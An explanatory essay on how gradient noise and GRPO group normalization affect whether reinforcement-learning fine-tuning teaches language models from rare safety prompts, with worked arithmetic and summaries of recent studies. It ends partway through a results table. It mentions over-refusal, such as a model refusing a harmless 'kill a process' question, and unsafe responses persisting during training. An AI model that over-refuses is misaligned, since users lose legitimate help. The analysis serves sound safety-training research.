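# Does gradient noise in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning stop models from learning rare safety examples?

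## How a batch of prompts becomes a training step

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. They then train it on example conversations with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to a set of prompts, an automatic procedure scores them, and training adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

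Most prompts in this last stage have nothing to do with safety. They ask for proofs, programs, summaries or help with a spreadsheet, and developers mix in a smaller number to teach the model to behave safely. The company Reflection gave safety tasks a fixed weight of 5% in the mix used to train one component of its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the 12,000 questions about harmlessness make up about 7 or 8% of the reinforcement-learning questions. The model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) went through several stages of reinforcement learning, and only the later ones included safety data, as one of four groups of data.

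Each training step updates the parameters using a random sample of prompts and a random sample of answers, so the direction of the update is partly random. If one prompt in twenty concerns safety, noise from the other nineteen might outweigh its effect on the update.

### Sampling, scoring, updating

The usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw P prompts from the training mix.
2. Sample G responses to each prompt from the current model. Each response is a *rollout*, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a *group*.
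3. Give every rollout a reward, which is a number saying how good it was.
4. Turn the rewards into *advantages*, which say how much better or worse each rollout scored than a baseline.
5. Compute the gradient for each rollout, multiply it by the advantage, average over the batch, and let the optimizer move the parameters once.

Each training step in *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. The system generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512, so the later batches in each round came from a slightly outdated model. The A.X K2 runs used 80 prompts per batch.

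The gradient in step 5 is a list with one entry per parameter, showing how the average reward would change if that parameter moved a little. One cannot compute it by differentiating the reward, since the reward may come from a human-written rule or another model's verdict. But the probability that the model assigns to a given response is a smooth function of the parameters, and that is enough. Write x for a prompt, y for a rollout, R(x, y) for its reward and π_θ(y | x) for the probability of y under a model with parameters θ. The gradient of the expected reward J is then

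∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where E stands for the average over all prompts in the mix and all responses the model might give. The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. So the formula adds up these directions, and each counts in proportion to its reward.

Training can't average the gradient over all possible prompts and responses, so it uses the average over one batch. The random difference between the batch's gradient and the expected gradient is called *gradient noise*.

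Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying method, REINFORCE, to a 1992 paper by Williams and describe the baseline as textbook variance reduction. Subtracting it does not change the average gradient estimate, provided that the baseline does not depend on the rollout in question. The probabilities of all responses must sum to one, so raising some means lowering others. As a result, the average of ∇ log π_θ(y | x) over responses sampled from the model is exactly zero, and multiplying it by a constant baseline still gives zero.

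What should the baseline be? The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper option under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It compares each rollout with the others in its own group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

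Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and A_i is its advantage, which is the same for every token in the rollout. The full GRPO objective also includes a clipping rule, which limits how much any one rollout can influence the update, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Clipping has no effect on rollouts fresh from the current model. For these rollouts, apart from the penalty and some averaging over tokens, the gradient is the policy gradient above with A_i in place of the reward.

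### One group of eight

Suppose a prompt asks for help with something dangerous, and the model generates eight rollouts. Four refuse, which is safe and gets a reward of 1, and four comply, which is unsafe and gets 0. The mean reward is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each safe rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each unsafe one has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

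The standard deviation formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size, which gives exactly ±1. Software that divides by the group size minus one would give about ±0.94, but the difference doesn't matter here.

Averaged over the group, the gradient is half the difference between the average direction that makes the safe answers more likely and the average direction that makes the unsafe answers more likely. Whatever the eight rollouts have in common, such as the language they are written in, largely cancels. The model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout gets the same reward because, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the advantages are then all zero.

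The training step then averages this group's contribution with the others. In a step of 32 prompts, the group has a weight of 1/32, and the other 31 groups may all be about algebra.

### What counts as a safety prompt

A safety prompt is one included in the mix to teach safe behaviour. It might be a plain request for something harmful, a "jailbreak" that hides the request behind a story or an encoding, or a tool-use task in which a web page contains malicious instructions. The Beam mix has all three kinds, and some span several turns of conversation.

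It also has harmless prompts, because a model rewarded only for refusing could earn full marks by refusing everything. Developers call the milder version of this *over-refusal*, as when a model turns down a question about how to kill a stuck computer process because of the word "kill". Reflection included one harmless safety prompt for every five harmful ones. Under its scoring rule, refusing or steering elsewhere passes on a harmful request and fails on a harmless one, and answering is scored the opposite way. OpenAI's earlier *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) similarly separated prompts to comply with from prompts to refuse, and checked for over-refusal on 198 innocent but alarming-sounding prompts from XSTest, a public test set.

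Reflection's safety tasks had one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones, so harmless prompts made up a sixth of them. If the 5% weight translates directly into prompts, harmless prompts were less than 1% of the whole mix. Any difficulty in learning from rare prompts should therefore affect them more than the harmful ones, and a model that failed to learn from them would refuse too many harmless requests rather than comply with dangerous ones.

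Some rewards are graded scores rather than pass or fail. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and used its score as a reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a scheme that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One model rates how well a response follows the safety policy (s) and another rates how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. A seriously unsafe answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is, and a curt refusal scores low because it is unhelpful. A refusal that offers a safe alternative can score well.

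The choice of reward changes the arithmetic above. With pass-or-fail rewards, eight refusals of a harmful request all get the same reward, so the group produces no gradient. Under the product rule, the same eight can differ in helpfulness, so the group still produces a gradient, but it affects how the model refuses rather than whether it does. For simplicity, most of what follows treats rewards as 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, although real systems often use finer scales.

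### Two kinds of rarity

"Rare safety examples" can mean two quite different things.

Safety prompts may be rare in the mix. Their fraction of the mix is the *safety share*, f, which was about 5% in the Beam run. The developers choose f and can easily change it.

Unsafe behaviour may also be rare on the safety prompts themselves. Call the probability that a single rollout on a safety prompt is unsafe the *failure rate*, q, and the corresponding safe rate p = 1 − q. Developers do not choose q directly. It depends on the model and on how hard the prompts are, it differs from prompt to prompt, and it falls as training succeeds. (For the harmless prompts, the failure to count is a refusal.)

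In a training step the size of *DeepSeek-R1*'s, with f = 5%, the 32 prompts include 1.6 safety prompts on average, which yield about 26 rollouts. If q is 50%, about 13 of those rollouts are unsafe, and nearly every safety group has a good mix of safe and unsafe rollouts. If q is 2%, the average step contains only half an unsafe rollout. The average is the same if f rises to 50% and q falls to 0.2%, even though safety prompts then fill half the batch. Adding more prompts of the same kind would therefore be an inefficient way to get more unsafe rollouts.

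Developers have some indirect control over q because they select the prompts. Reflection dropped the safety tasks that the model already handled reliably after supervised fine-tuning, so that training would focus on the rest. This raises the average failure rate among the remaining tasks. In practice, q is not always tiny. In Reflection's own conversational tests, the finished model refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests, so it failed on roughly one in nine. However, these were test prompts rather than training prompts, and the average may combine some kinds of harm with failure rates near zero and others with high rates.

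### Three claims inside one worry

People who worry that gradient noise stops a model from learning safety may have any of three claims in mind.

1. *Noise from other prompts hides the safety gradient.* The safety prompts supply a useful push, but random variation from the much more numerous other prompts is so large that the push is lost.
2. *The advantage estimator is unreliable on safety prompts.* The trouble starts within the group, before any averaging with other prompts. A handful of rollouts gives a poor estimate of how the model usually behaves, or contains no failure to learn from.
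3. *Safety prompts get less than their share of the update.* Even with all randomness averaged away, something in the way the training code weights rollouts leaves the safety prompts with, say, 1% of the update when they are 5% of the batch.

The claim about hidden gradients assumes that a single step is mostly noise, and there is good evidence for this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and varied the number of prompts per step. The expected gradient does not depend on the batch size, whereas the noise is inversely proportional to its square root. Between 64 and 1,024 prompts per step, the length of the measured gradient shrank almost exactly as pure noise would. The decline clearly flattened only between 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, at the top of their range. With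 a suitably adjusted learning rate, the runs with 128 to 1,024 prompts per step still all reached about 77% on two sets of competition problems after the same number of rollouts. So a run can make steady progress even when a single step is mostly noise. Whether this holds for a 5% minority of the prompts depends on how signal and noise add up over many steps.

Unreliable advantages are a different problem, partly because signal is missing. A group without a failure has no noise to average away, but it also gives the model nothing to learn from. When rewards have finer scales, dividing by a small standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) uses the term "phantom advantages" for the resulting full-sized advantages that separate one failed rollout from another.

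Dividing by the standard deviation also has a systematic effect, separate from the noise. Ge and colleagues show that if the true standard deviation for each prompt were known, GRPO's expected gradient for that prompt would be the ordinary policy gradient divided by that standard deviation. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the division multiplies the gradient by 2 on a prompt with a safe rate of 50% and by about 7 on one with a safe rate of 98%. Relative to the plain policy gradient, this systematically favours prompts on which failures are rare. Only the error from estimating the mean and standard deviation with 8 or 16 rollouts is due to an unreliable estimator.

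In Beam's supervised stage, safety examples were 1.62% of the training conversations but 0.18% of the tokens, because they were short. A loss that averages over tokens would give them about a ninth of the weight in the update that their share of conversations suggests. Whether something similar happens in reinforcement learning depends on how the code averages over rollouts and tokens.

The first two claims are about variance or missing signal, and the third is about bias, meaning a gap between the average update and the one the developers intended. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* reports that results after reinforcement learning are "often high variance", and averages its scores over five late checkpoints for that reason. This fits the general worry, but the variation could come from any part of the training mix,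 so it does not show that the model failed to learn from safety prompts in particular.

These problems also have different remedies. If noise from other prompts is the obstacle, averaging more helps, through either larger batches or more steps at a lower learning rate. If safety groups lack contrast, more rollouts per prompt or harder prompts help. Weighting those groups more heavily does nothing, because their advantages are zero. If safety prompts get too little weight, increasing their weight fixes the problem, while larger batches would only reproduce the wrong proportions more precisely.

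## How noise from common prompts affects learning from rare ones

Noisy steps can add up to steady progress because the noise in one step is unrelated to the noise in the next and tends to cancel, while the expected gradient keeps roughly the same direction. When safety prompts are 5% of the mix, most of the noise comes from other prompts. Whether it cancels quickly enough depends mainly on how much of it lies along the direction that makes the model safer.

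### Signal and noise along one direction

We define that direction, u, as the direction of the expected gradient on safety prompts. A small step along u raises the average safety reward more than an equal step in any other direction, and a small step at right angles to u leaves it unchanged. To a first approximation, then, we can take each prompt's gradient (the advantage-weighted average over its group) and keep only its component along u.

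Suppose that this component has mean m and standard deviation s_s across safety prompts. Across the other prompts it has standard deviation s_o and a mean of zero, so the other tasks are neutral for safety on average. Each step averages P prompts, and a fraction f of them are safety prompts. Added up over T steps, the gradient along u has

signal = T · f · m

noise = √( T · (f·s_s² + (1 − f)·s_o²) / P )

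The learning rate multiplies both, so it does not affect their ratio. The signal grows in proportion to T and the noise only in proportion to √T, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves as the square root of the number of steps. (The exact variance has one more term, f(1 − f)m², because the number of safety prompts varies from batch to batch. It is negligible when m is much smaller than s_s.)

Suppose each step uses 32 prompts, f = 5%, the mean safety gradient is a tenth as large as its standard deviation, and other prompts are just as noisy along u as safety prompts. In a single step, the noise is then 35 times as large as the signal. The accumulated signal is 0.9 times as large as the accumulated noise after 1,000 steps, and 2.8 times as large after 10,000. If nothing else corrected the noise, the model would have about a one-in-five chance of being further back along u after 1,000 steps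 than when it started.

### What the other prompts cost

Part of that poor ratio has nothing to do with the other prompts. The run simply contained few safety prompts, about 1,600 in 1,000 steps. To isolate the effect of the other prompts, compare the run with one that uses the same number of safety prompts on their own, in batches of fP. Its signal-to-noise ratio is m·√(T·f·P) / s_s, which comes to 4.0 in the example. Mixing in the other prompts multiplies this ratio by

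√( f / (f + (1 − f)·k²) ), where k = s_o / s_s

The number k measures overlap. It is 1 if an ordinary prompt is as noisy along u as a safety prompt, and 0 if ordinary prompts never move the model along u.

| Safety share f | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

At a safety share of 5%, full overlap cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to 22% of its value with safety prompts alone, and making up the difference would take 20 times as many steps. With k = 0.1, the ratio is 92% of that value, and 19% more steps would be enough.

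This formula doesn't include the total amount of noise. A language model has billions of parameters, so noise can be large in total yet small along any one direction. If the noise from algebra prompts were 100 times as long as the safety gradient but spread evenly over a million directions, its component along u would be only a tenth as long as the safety gradient. The overall gradient noise in a run is therefore a poor guide to whether the run can learn from its safety prompts. To hide the safety gradient, the noise would have to be concentrated along u.

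### Three assumptions

The calculation assumes that other tasks are neutral on average, that the safety gradient stays constant, and that the reward has no curvature. The result is most sensitive to the first assumption. If the gradients from other prompts have mean m_o along u, the expected movement per step is f·m + (1 − f)·m_o. At f = 5%, this is zero when m_o = −m/19. The run therefore makes no progress on safety if ordinary prompts push against it, on average, about a twentieth as hard as safety prompts push for it. An equally small push toward safety doubles the progress. Both effects are biases rather than noise, so averaging doesn't change them.

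A constant gradient is probably too pessimistic an assumption. If noise carries the model backwards, it fails more often on safety prompts, and their gradient usually grows and pulls it forward again. One can model this by letting m = a·z, where z is the remaining distance to the best point along u and a is a constant. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the random error in z then stops growing and settles at a variance of about

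η · (f·s_s² + (1 − f)·s_o²) / (2·a·f·P)

Without overlap, f cancels out, so rare safety prompts end up with the same residual error as common ones but take longer to get there. With full overlap, the residual variance is proportional to 1/f. Lowering the learning rate reduces this variance proportionally but requires proportionally more steps. Developers usually tune one learning rate for the whole mix, and a rate that suits mathematics could leave more residual noise in safety behaviour than they would accept if they were tuning for safety alone.

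The assumption about curvature needs some older theory.

### How large a batch a rare task needs

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, wanted to predict how large a batch can usefully be. They defined the *gradient noise scale*,

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

where G is the expected gradient, Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples, and tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances over all parameters. Under their assumptions, and with the best learning rate for each batch size, a step on B examples achieves a fraction 1 / (1 + B_simple/B) of the improvement that a noiseless step would bring. When the batch equals the noise scale, a step achieves half.

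When the batch is far below a turning point called the *critical batch size*, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step, so the progress per example hardly changes. Far above that size, extra examples are mostly wasted. In McCandlish and colleagues' experiments, the critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a small image-compressing network to at least 10 million observations for an agent playing the video game Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted it to within an order of magnitude. They expected larger noise scales in reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, and cautioned that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales.

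The safety component is a case in point. Setting signal equal to noise for a single step gives the number of prompts at which the two balance along u:

P* = (s_s/m)² · ( 1/f + (1 − f)·k²/f² )

The factor (s_s/m)² is the batch size that safety training would need on its own. Without overlap, P* grows as 1/f, so each batch must contain the same number of safety prompts whatever the value of f. With k = 1, the bracketed term equals exactly 1/f².

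With m a tenth of s_s as before, safety training alone needs 100 prompts per step. When safety prompts are 5% of a mix, the total rises to 2,000 with no overlap, about 2,400 with slight overlap (k = 0.1), and 40,000 with full overlap. At 1%, the figures are 10,000, about 20,000 and a million. Slight overlap matters more as safety prompts get rarer, and it accounts for most of the prompts needed once the safety share f falls below about k².

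Models can still learn from batches smaller than these. A run with 128 prompts per step and a P* of 40,000 still learns about safety, but it needs more steps because each one is noisier.

The noise scale is also only a rough guide to actual batch sizes. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of two OLMo language models during pretraining and trained briefly from each with a range of batch sizes to find the critical batch size, the largest that did not hurt training. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. They point out that the theory assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions, whereas developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. In *OpenGNS* (2026), Aach, Wang and colleagues compared the noise scale with the critical batch size across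 433 training runs and found that it tended to be too high for image classification and too low for language modelling and image generation. None of those runs used reinforcement learning. The formula for P* is therefore more useful for showing how the requirement changes with f and k than for choosing a batch size.

The 2018 theory also gives a more exact noise scale, tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG), which does not rely on the assumption about curvature. Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The numerator adds up the noise in every direction, weighted by how sharply the loss curves there. Noise at right angles to u can therefore still do harm if safe behaviour is fragile in those directions. This harm grows with the square of the learning rate, while the useful movement grows only in proportion to it, so a small learning rate limits the harm.

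PPO can also reduce noise without larger batches. Its second network, the critic, predicts rewards, which can lower the noise scale. But *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) warns that relying on an imperfect critic can turn the expected update away from the true gradient, and larger batches cannot remove this error.

### Evidence from runs dominated by noise

The batch-size sweep by Li and colleagues at Tencent is a good check on the general account. They used 4,853 mathematics problems, having excluded any that the model always or never solved, and they sampled problems with a success rate near one half more often.

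As the number of prompts per step (P) rose from 64 to 1,024, the gradient's length fell as P^−0.468, compared with P^−0.5 for pure noise, but the learning curves still matched when plotted against the number of rollouts. The runs with 2,048 and 4,096 prompts per step needed 60% more rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the gradient's length by 0.823, whereas pure noise would have given 0.707. If the squared length is |G|² + tr(Σ)/P, this implies a noise scale of roughly 3,700 prompts. The same value predicts an exponent of −0.46 for the smaller batches, close to the measured one. At 128 prompts per step, the total noise would then have been more than five times as long as the expected gradient, in a run that wasted almost nothing. The estimate is fragile, though, because the same calculation badly fits the results of a similar sweep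 that Li and colleagues ran with PPO on mathematics, science and logic.

The matching curves came from runs in which the learning rate rose with the square root of the batch size. When the team doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more rollouts to reach the target. Enlarging batches to help rare prompts without adjusting the learning rate may therefore slow learning from all prompts, including the safety examples.

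The square-root rule reflects how Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. When noise dominates, it determines most of that size. Noise from common prompts can therefore shorten the steps on parameters that safety shares with noisy tasks, as well as obscure the safety signal.

These results don't settle the question for a 5% minority, because the GRPO runs had only one kind of task and neither sweep included safety prompts. If P* for safety is well above the critical batch size for the rest of the mix, safety and the other tasks also need different batch sizes. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 prompts might make safety updates less noisy but waste rollouts on mathematics.

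### How much do different tasks overlap?

So far, k is unknown. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, coding and logic, and compared the resulting changes to the parameters. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, or *orthogonal*. The cosines between tasks averaged around 0.00001 after GRPO, and were 0.1 or more after supervised fine-tuning.

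Zhu and colleagues start their explanation from the cancellation within a GRPO group, which leaves only the differences between rollouts in the gradient. They prove that the expected inner product between the gradients of tasks i and j is at most V_i·V_j, where V measures how much the rollouts for a single prompt differ. They found that these differences are about a tenth as large as the rollouts' own gradient directions. Supervised fine-tuning has no such cancellation, so its bound depends on the full size of the gradients.

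However, this bound only limits size, so two tiny gradients could satisfy it while pointing in exactly the same direction. Zhu and colleagues get orthogonality by adding that independent random vectors in a very high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal. That holds if the vectors can point anywhere. If both tasks draw on the same small set of directions (say, those that control whether the model hedges or refuses), independent sampling does not make their gradients close to orthogonal.

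The measurements also have limits. They used a small model, only reasoning tasks, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. Most importantly, the cosines compare the final results of training, in which most of the noise has already cancelled. They are evidence for the neutrality assumption, that one task does not systematically push along another's direction, but not about k, which concerns the scatter of individual prompts. A task could push the model forward along u on half its prompts and back on the other half, and its final update would not show this.

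A tiny cosine can mislead even as evidence that training on one subject doesn't affect another. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, while training on science itself raised it to 48.5%. Mathematics training therefore produced over half the gain that science training did, although the cosines were near zero.

One reason is that cosines in very large spaces are hard to interpret. Two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports full-parameter cosines of around 0.006 in cases where there was a real correlation, which is about 200 times what chance would produce. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) addressed this problem by measuring two baselines,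 the cosine between random updates of the same shape and the cosine between two checkpoints of the same run. McClendon trained one 8-billion-parameter model on easy tasks and another on medium ones from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps. The cosine between the two models' updates was 0.06 to 0.10, well above the random baseline and well below the checkpoint baseline. Even for two difficulty levels of one benchmark, the updates were almost orthogonal, though they had a small shared part that grew during training.

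Any attempt to infer k from a cosine has the same problem. Suppose all prompts have gradients of equal length and the mean safety gradient is small compared with its noise. Then k is roughly the typical cosine between an ordinary prompt's gradient and u, divided by the typical cosine between a single safety prompt's gradient and u. A single safety prompt's gradient is mostly noise, so its cosine with u may also be tiny. If the ordinary-prompt cosine is 0.001, k is 0.1 when the safety-prompt cosine is 0.01, and the ordinary prompts hardly matter, but k is 1 when the safety-prompt cosine is also 0.001. To measure k, one would have to estimate u from many safety prompts, project the gradients of individual prompts of both kinds onto it, and compare the spread of the projections for each kind. None of the studies described here did this.

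### Overlap between helpfulness and safety

The closest measurement on safety is in *ORPG*, by Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general instructions, using one reward model to score each response for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. At every update, they computed a separate gradient for each reward over all parameters. When they simply added the two gradients, the cosine between them averaged 0.69 in the first third of training, 0.62 in the second and 0.52 in the last, and it was never negative. With their own method of combining the gradients, which scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the average cosine fell to 0.27 in the last third, and the gradients conflicted in 19% of updates in that period.

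These cosines are thousands of times larger than those of Zhu and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Fang and colleagues scored the same rollouts twice, so both gradients came from the same responses and shared much of their noise. Gradients don't share noise this way when the safety prompts are separate from the rest of the mix. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that gradients in reinforcement learning are orthogonal in general. It also suggests that training for helpfulness can push a model towards harmlessness early on and partly against it later. If so, no single value of m_o describes a whole run.

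The *alignment tax*, the loss of general ability that safety training can cause, is also a hint that safety and capability gradients conflict. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) addresses this loss by removing the part of each safety update that would harm other abilities to first order. Inner products are symmetric, so if a safety gradient opposes a capability gradient, training on that capability also harms safety to first order. When safety makes up 5% of training, there is 19 times as much capability training. But some of the alignment tax may come from curvature, whose effects need not be symmetric.

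### Damage without opposing gradients

Curvature seems to matter in practice. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. The mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. In a separate run that mixed all four domains, the cosine similarity between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero.

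Ding and colleagues found that, despite this near-zero average, the two gradients consistently opposed each other in some parts of the network and agreed in others. Changes from the later stages also affected mathematics through neurons that both tasks used heavily. The mathematics loss curved 4 to 7 times as sharply along the changes the researchers selected as along comparable random directions. Reverting a small, selected part of the changes recovered 57% of the mathematics accuracy lost to training on question answering.

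*One Step, One Lead* (2026) describes a similar pattern in mixed training. A Qwen3-4B model trained on four domains together did worse than copies trained on each domain separately, and substantial damage occurred even when the gradients were aligned (9 of the 16 replicates had a positive cosine). But when Zhu and colleagues trained all the parameters of their 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of four tasks, it scored within one point of the single-task models on all six benchmarks.

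An average can also hide differences between prompts. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a model trained on several domains did better than a mathematics-only model on 16 of 30 competition problems, worse on 11 and the same on 3. Training on other tasks could likewise leave a model's average safety unchanged while making it handle some kinds of harmful request worse.

Safety prompts in a mix are better protected than mathematics was in the sequence studied by Ding and colleagues, where the later stages contained no mathematics. If other tasks erode safe behaviour, the model starts to fail on safety prompts again, and those failures produce a corrective gradient. A short return to mathematics at the end of the sequence brought the mathematics score back to 66.0. But mixing equal amounts of all four domains in every batch did not prevent the loss entirely, and the final mathematics score was still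 lower than that of the model trained on mathematics alone.

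## What group normalization does when failures are rare

When a model starts to fail on safety prompts again, it gets a corrective gradient only if the failures appear in its rollouts. In GRPO, the failure's group must also contain at least one safe rollout. With pass-or-fail rewards, the failure rate and the group size therefore determine how often a safety prompt contributes to the update.

### How often a group is informative

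Suppose the G rollouts for a prompt are independent and each is safe with probability p. They are all safe with probability p^G and all unsafe with probability (1 − p)^G, so

P(informative group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table gives this probability for several failure rates and group sizes. The formula is symmetric, so a failure rate of 99% gives the same result as one of 1%.

| Failure rate q | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
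|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

Suppose a training step has 256 prompts with eight rollouts each, 2% of the prompts are safety prompts, and the failure rate is 1%. The step then contains about five safety prompts, and on average 0.4 of their groups are informative. About two steps in three have no informative safety group. Over 1,000 steps, the run produces about 400 informative safety groups, nearly all with exactly one failure.

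Real prompts differ in difficulty, which further reduces the number of informative groups. Suppose the model fails half the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, so its average failure rate is 5%. Then about 10% of groups are informative, rather than the 34% in the table. The average failure rate over a whole test set is therefore a poor guide to how many groups in a run will be informative.

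On average, grouping keeps most of the safety signal. If the group mean is subtracted without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected gradient from a group is exactly (1 − 1/G) times the true policy gradient, whatever the failure rate. In the example, each step has about 41 safety rollouts with an average of 0.41 failures, the same as it would have without groups, and almost every failure makes its own group informative.

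The true gradient is small when failures are very rare or very common. With pass-or-fail rewards and a failure rate of p, it equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average direction that makes safe answers more likely and the average direction that makes unsafe ones more likely. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a failure rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, and the choice of baseline doesn't change it.

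Xu and Ding (2025) attribute a larger loss to grouping in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. They estimate that zero-advantage groups multiply the gradient's variance by 1/p, where p is the probability that a group contains both safe and unsafe rollouts. With eight rollouts and a 1% failure rate, that factor would be about 13. Their alternative samples one rollout per prompt and compares its reward with a running estimate of the model's success rate on that prompt. But on a prompt with a 99% safe rate, a safe rollout would get an advantage of only about +0.01, and about 99% of the expected gradient would still come from the failures. The formula therefore overstates how much grouping loses on such prompts.

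Zero-advantage groups were common in their experiment. As they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO, the fraction of rollouts in such groups rose from about 60% to over 80%. The model's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems still improved from 48.1% to 55.7%.

### When the model is almost always safe

Rare failures are slow to disappear even without any noise. To see why, let a single number z be the log-odds of a safe answer on some prompt. When q is small, the slope of the safe rate with respect to z is about q. A policy-gradient step therefore raises z by ηq, where η is the learning rate, and this lowers the failure rate by about

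Δq = −η · q²

The q appears twice because failures are rare in the data and because a given change in z has less effect on q when q is close to zero. 1/q therefore grows at a steady rate. Reducing q from 2% to 1% takes 50/η steps, reducing it from 1% to 0.5% takes 100/η, and each further halving takes twice as long as the last.

At this point, the average safety reward has little room to improve, since eliminating a 1% failure rate raises it by only 0.01. But a deployed model with that failure rate would give 10,000 unsafe answers to a million harmful requests, so developers may care about the remaining failures far more than their effect on average reward would suggest. Noise from other prompts also matters most when failures are this rare. In the example above, an informative safety group arrives about once every two and a half steps, while about 250 other prompts contribute to every step.

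### When the model is almost always unsafe

The model has much more to learn from a prompt on which it nearly always fails, but a group of eight unsafe rollouts produces no more gradient than a group of eight safe ones. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They give the formula for informative groups as a theorem and call the loss of signal *advantage collapse*.

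In a preliminary study of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models trained on harmful prompts with pass-or-fail safety rewards, half of the eight-rollout groups were entirely unsafe. If every prompt had the same failure rate, that rate would have to be about 92%. More likely, the model failed almost every time on some prompts and much less often on others. Drawing rollouts until both outcomes appear takes a lot of compute here, since Xu and Ding's formula gives an average of 100 rollouts for a prompt with a 1% safe rate.

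Chen and colleagues also found that on difficult prompts the unsafe responses grew more varied in meaning during training while remaining frequent. They call this *unsafe diversification*. Their training objective had two terms besides the reward: a penalty for drifting from a reference model, with weight λ_KL, and a bonus for varied output (an *entropy bonus*), with weight λ_H. When all advantages are zero, only these two terms act on the prompt. Their second theorem says that if every response within reach is unsafe and gets the same reward, the best policy under the remaining terms is

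π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Any entropy bonus makes α less than 1, which flattens the distribution. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1.0, so α was one half, and a response that was 100 times as likely as another under the reference model would become only 10 times as likely. Without an entropy bonus, α is 1 and the theorem predicts no flattening. This explanation of unsafe diversification therefore applies only to runs with an entropy bonus, whereas advantage collapse can happen in any run with pass-or-fail rewards.

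Some evidence for the mechanism comes from outside safety. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents on puzzles and other tasks and sorted the prompts by how much the rewards varied within a group. The gradient from the reward grew with this variation. The gradient from the penalty and the entropy bonus was about the same for all prompts, so it dominated where the rewards barely differed.

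The next table shows how much this hurt the safety results by comparing the four main models of Chen and colleagues before and after plain GRPO. HarmBench is a test set of harmful requests, and the over-refusal rates come from XSTest. The average error is the mean of four rates: the over-refusal rate and the harmful-response rates on HarmBench and two other test sets.

| Model | Average error | HarmBench | Over-refusal |
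|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% → 24.9% | 38.2% → 32.6% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
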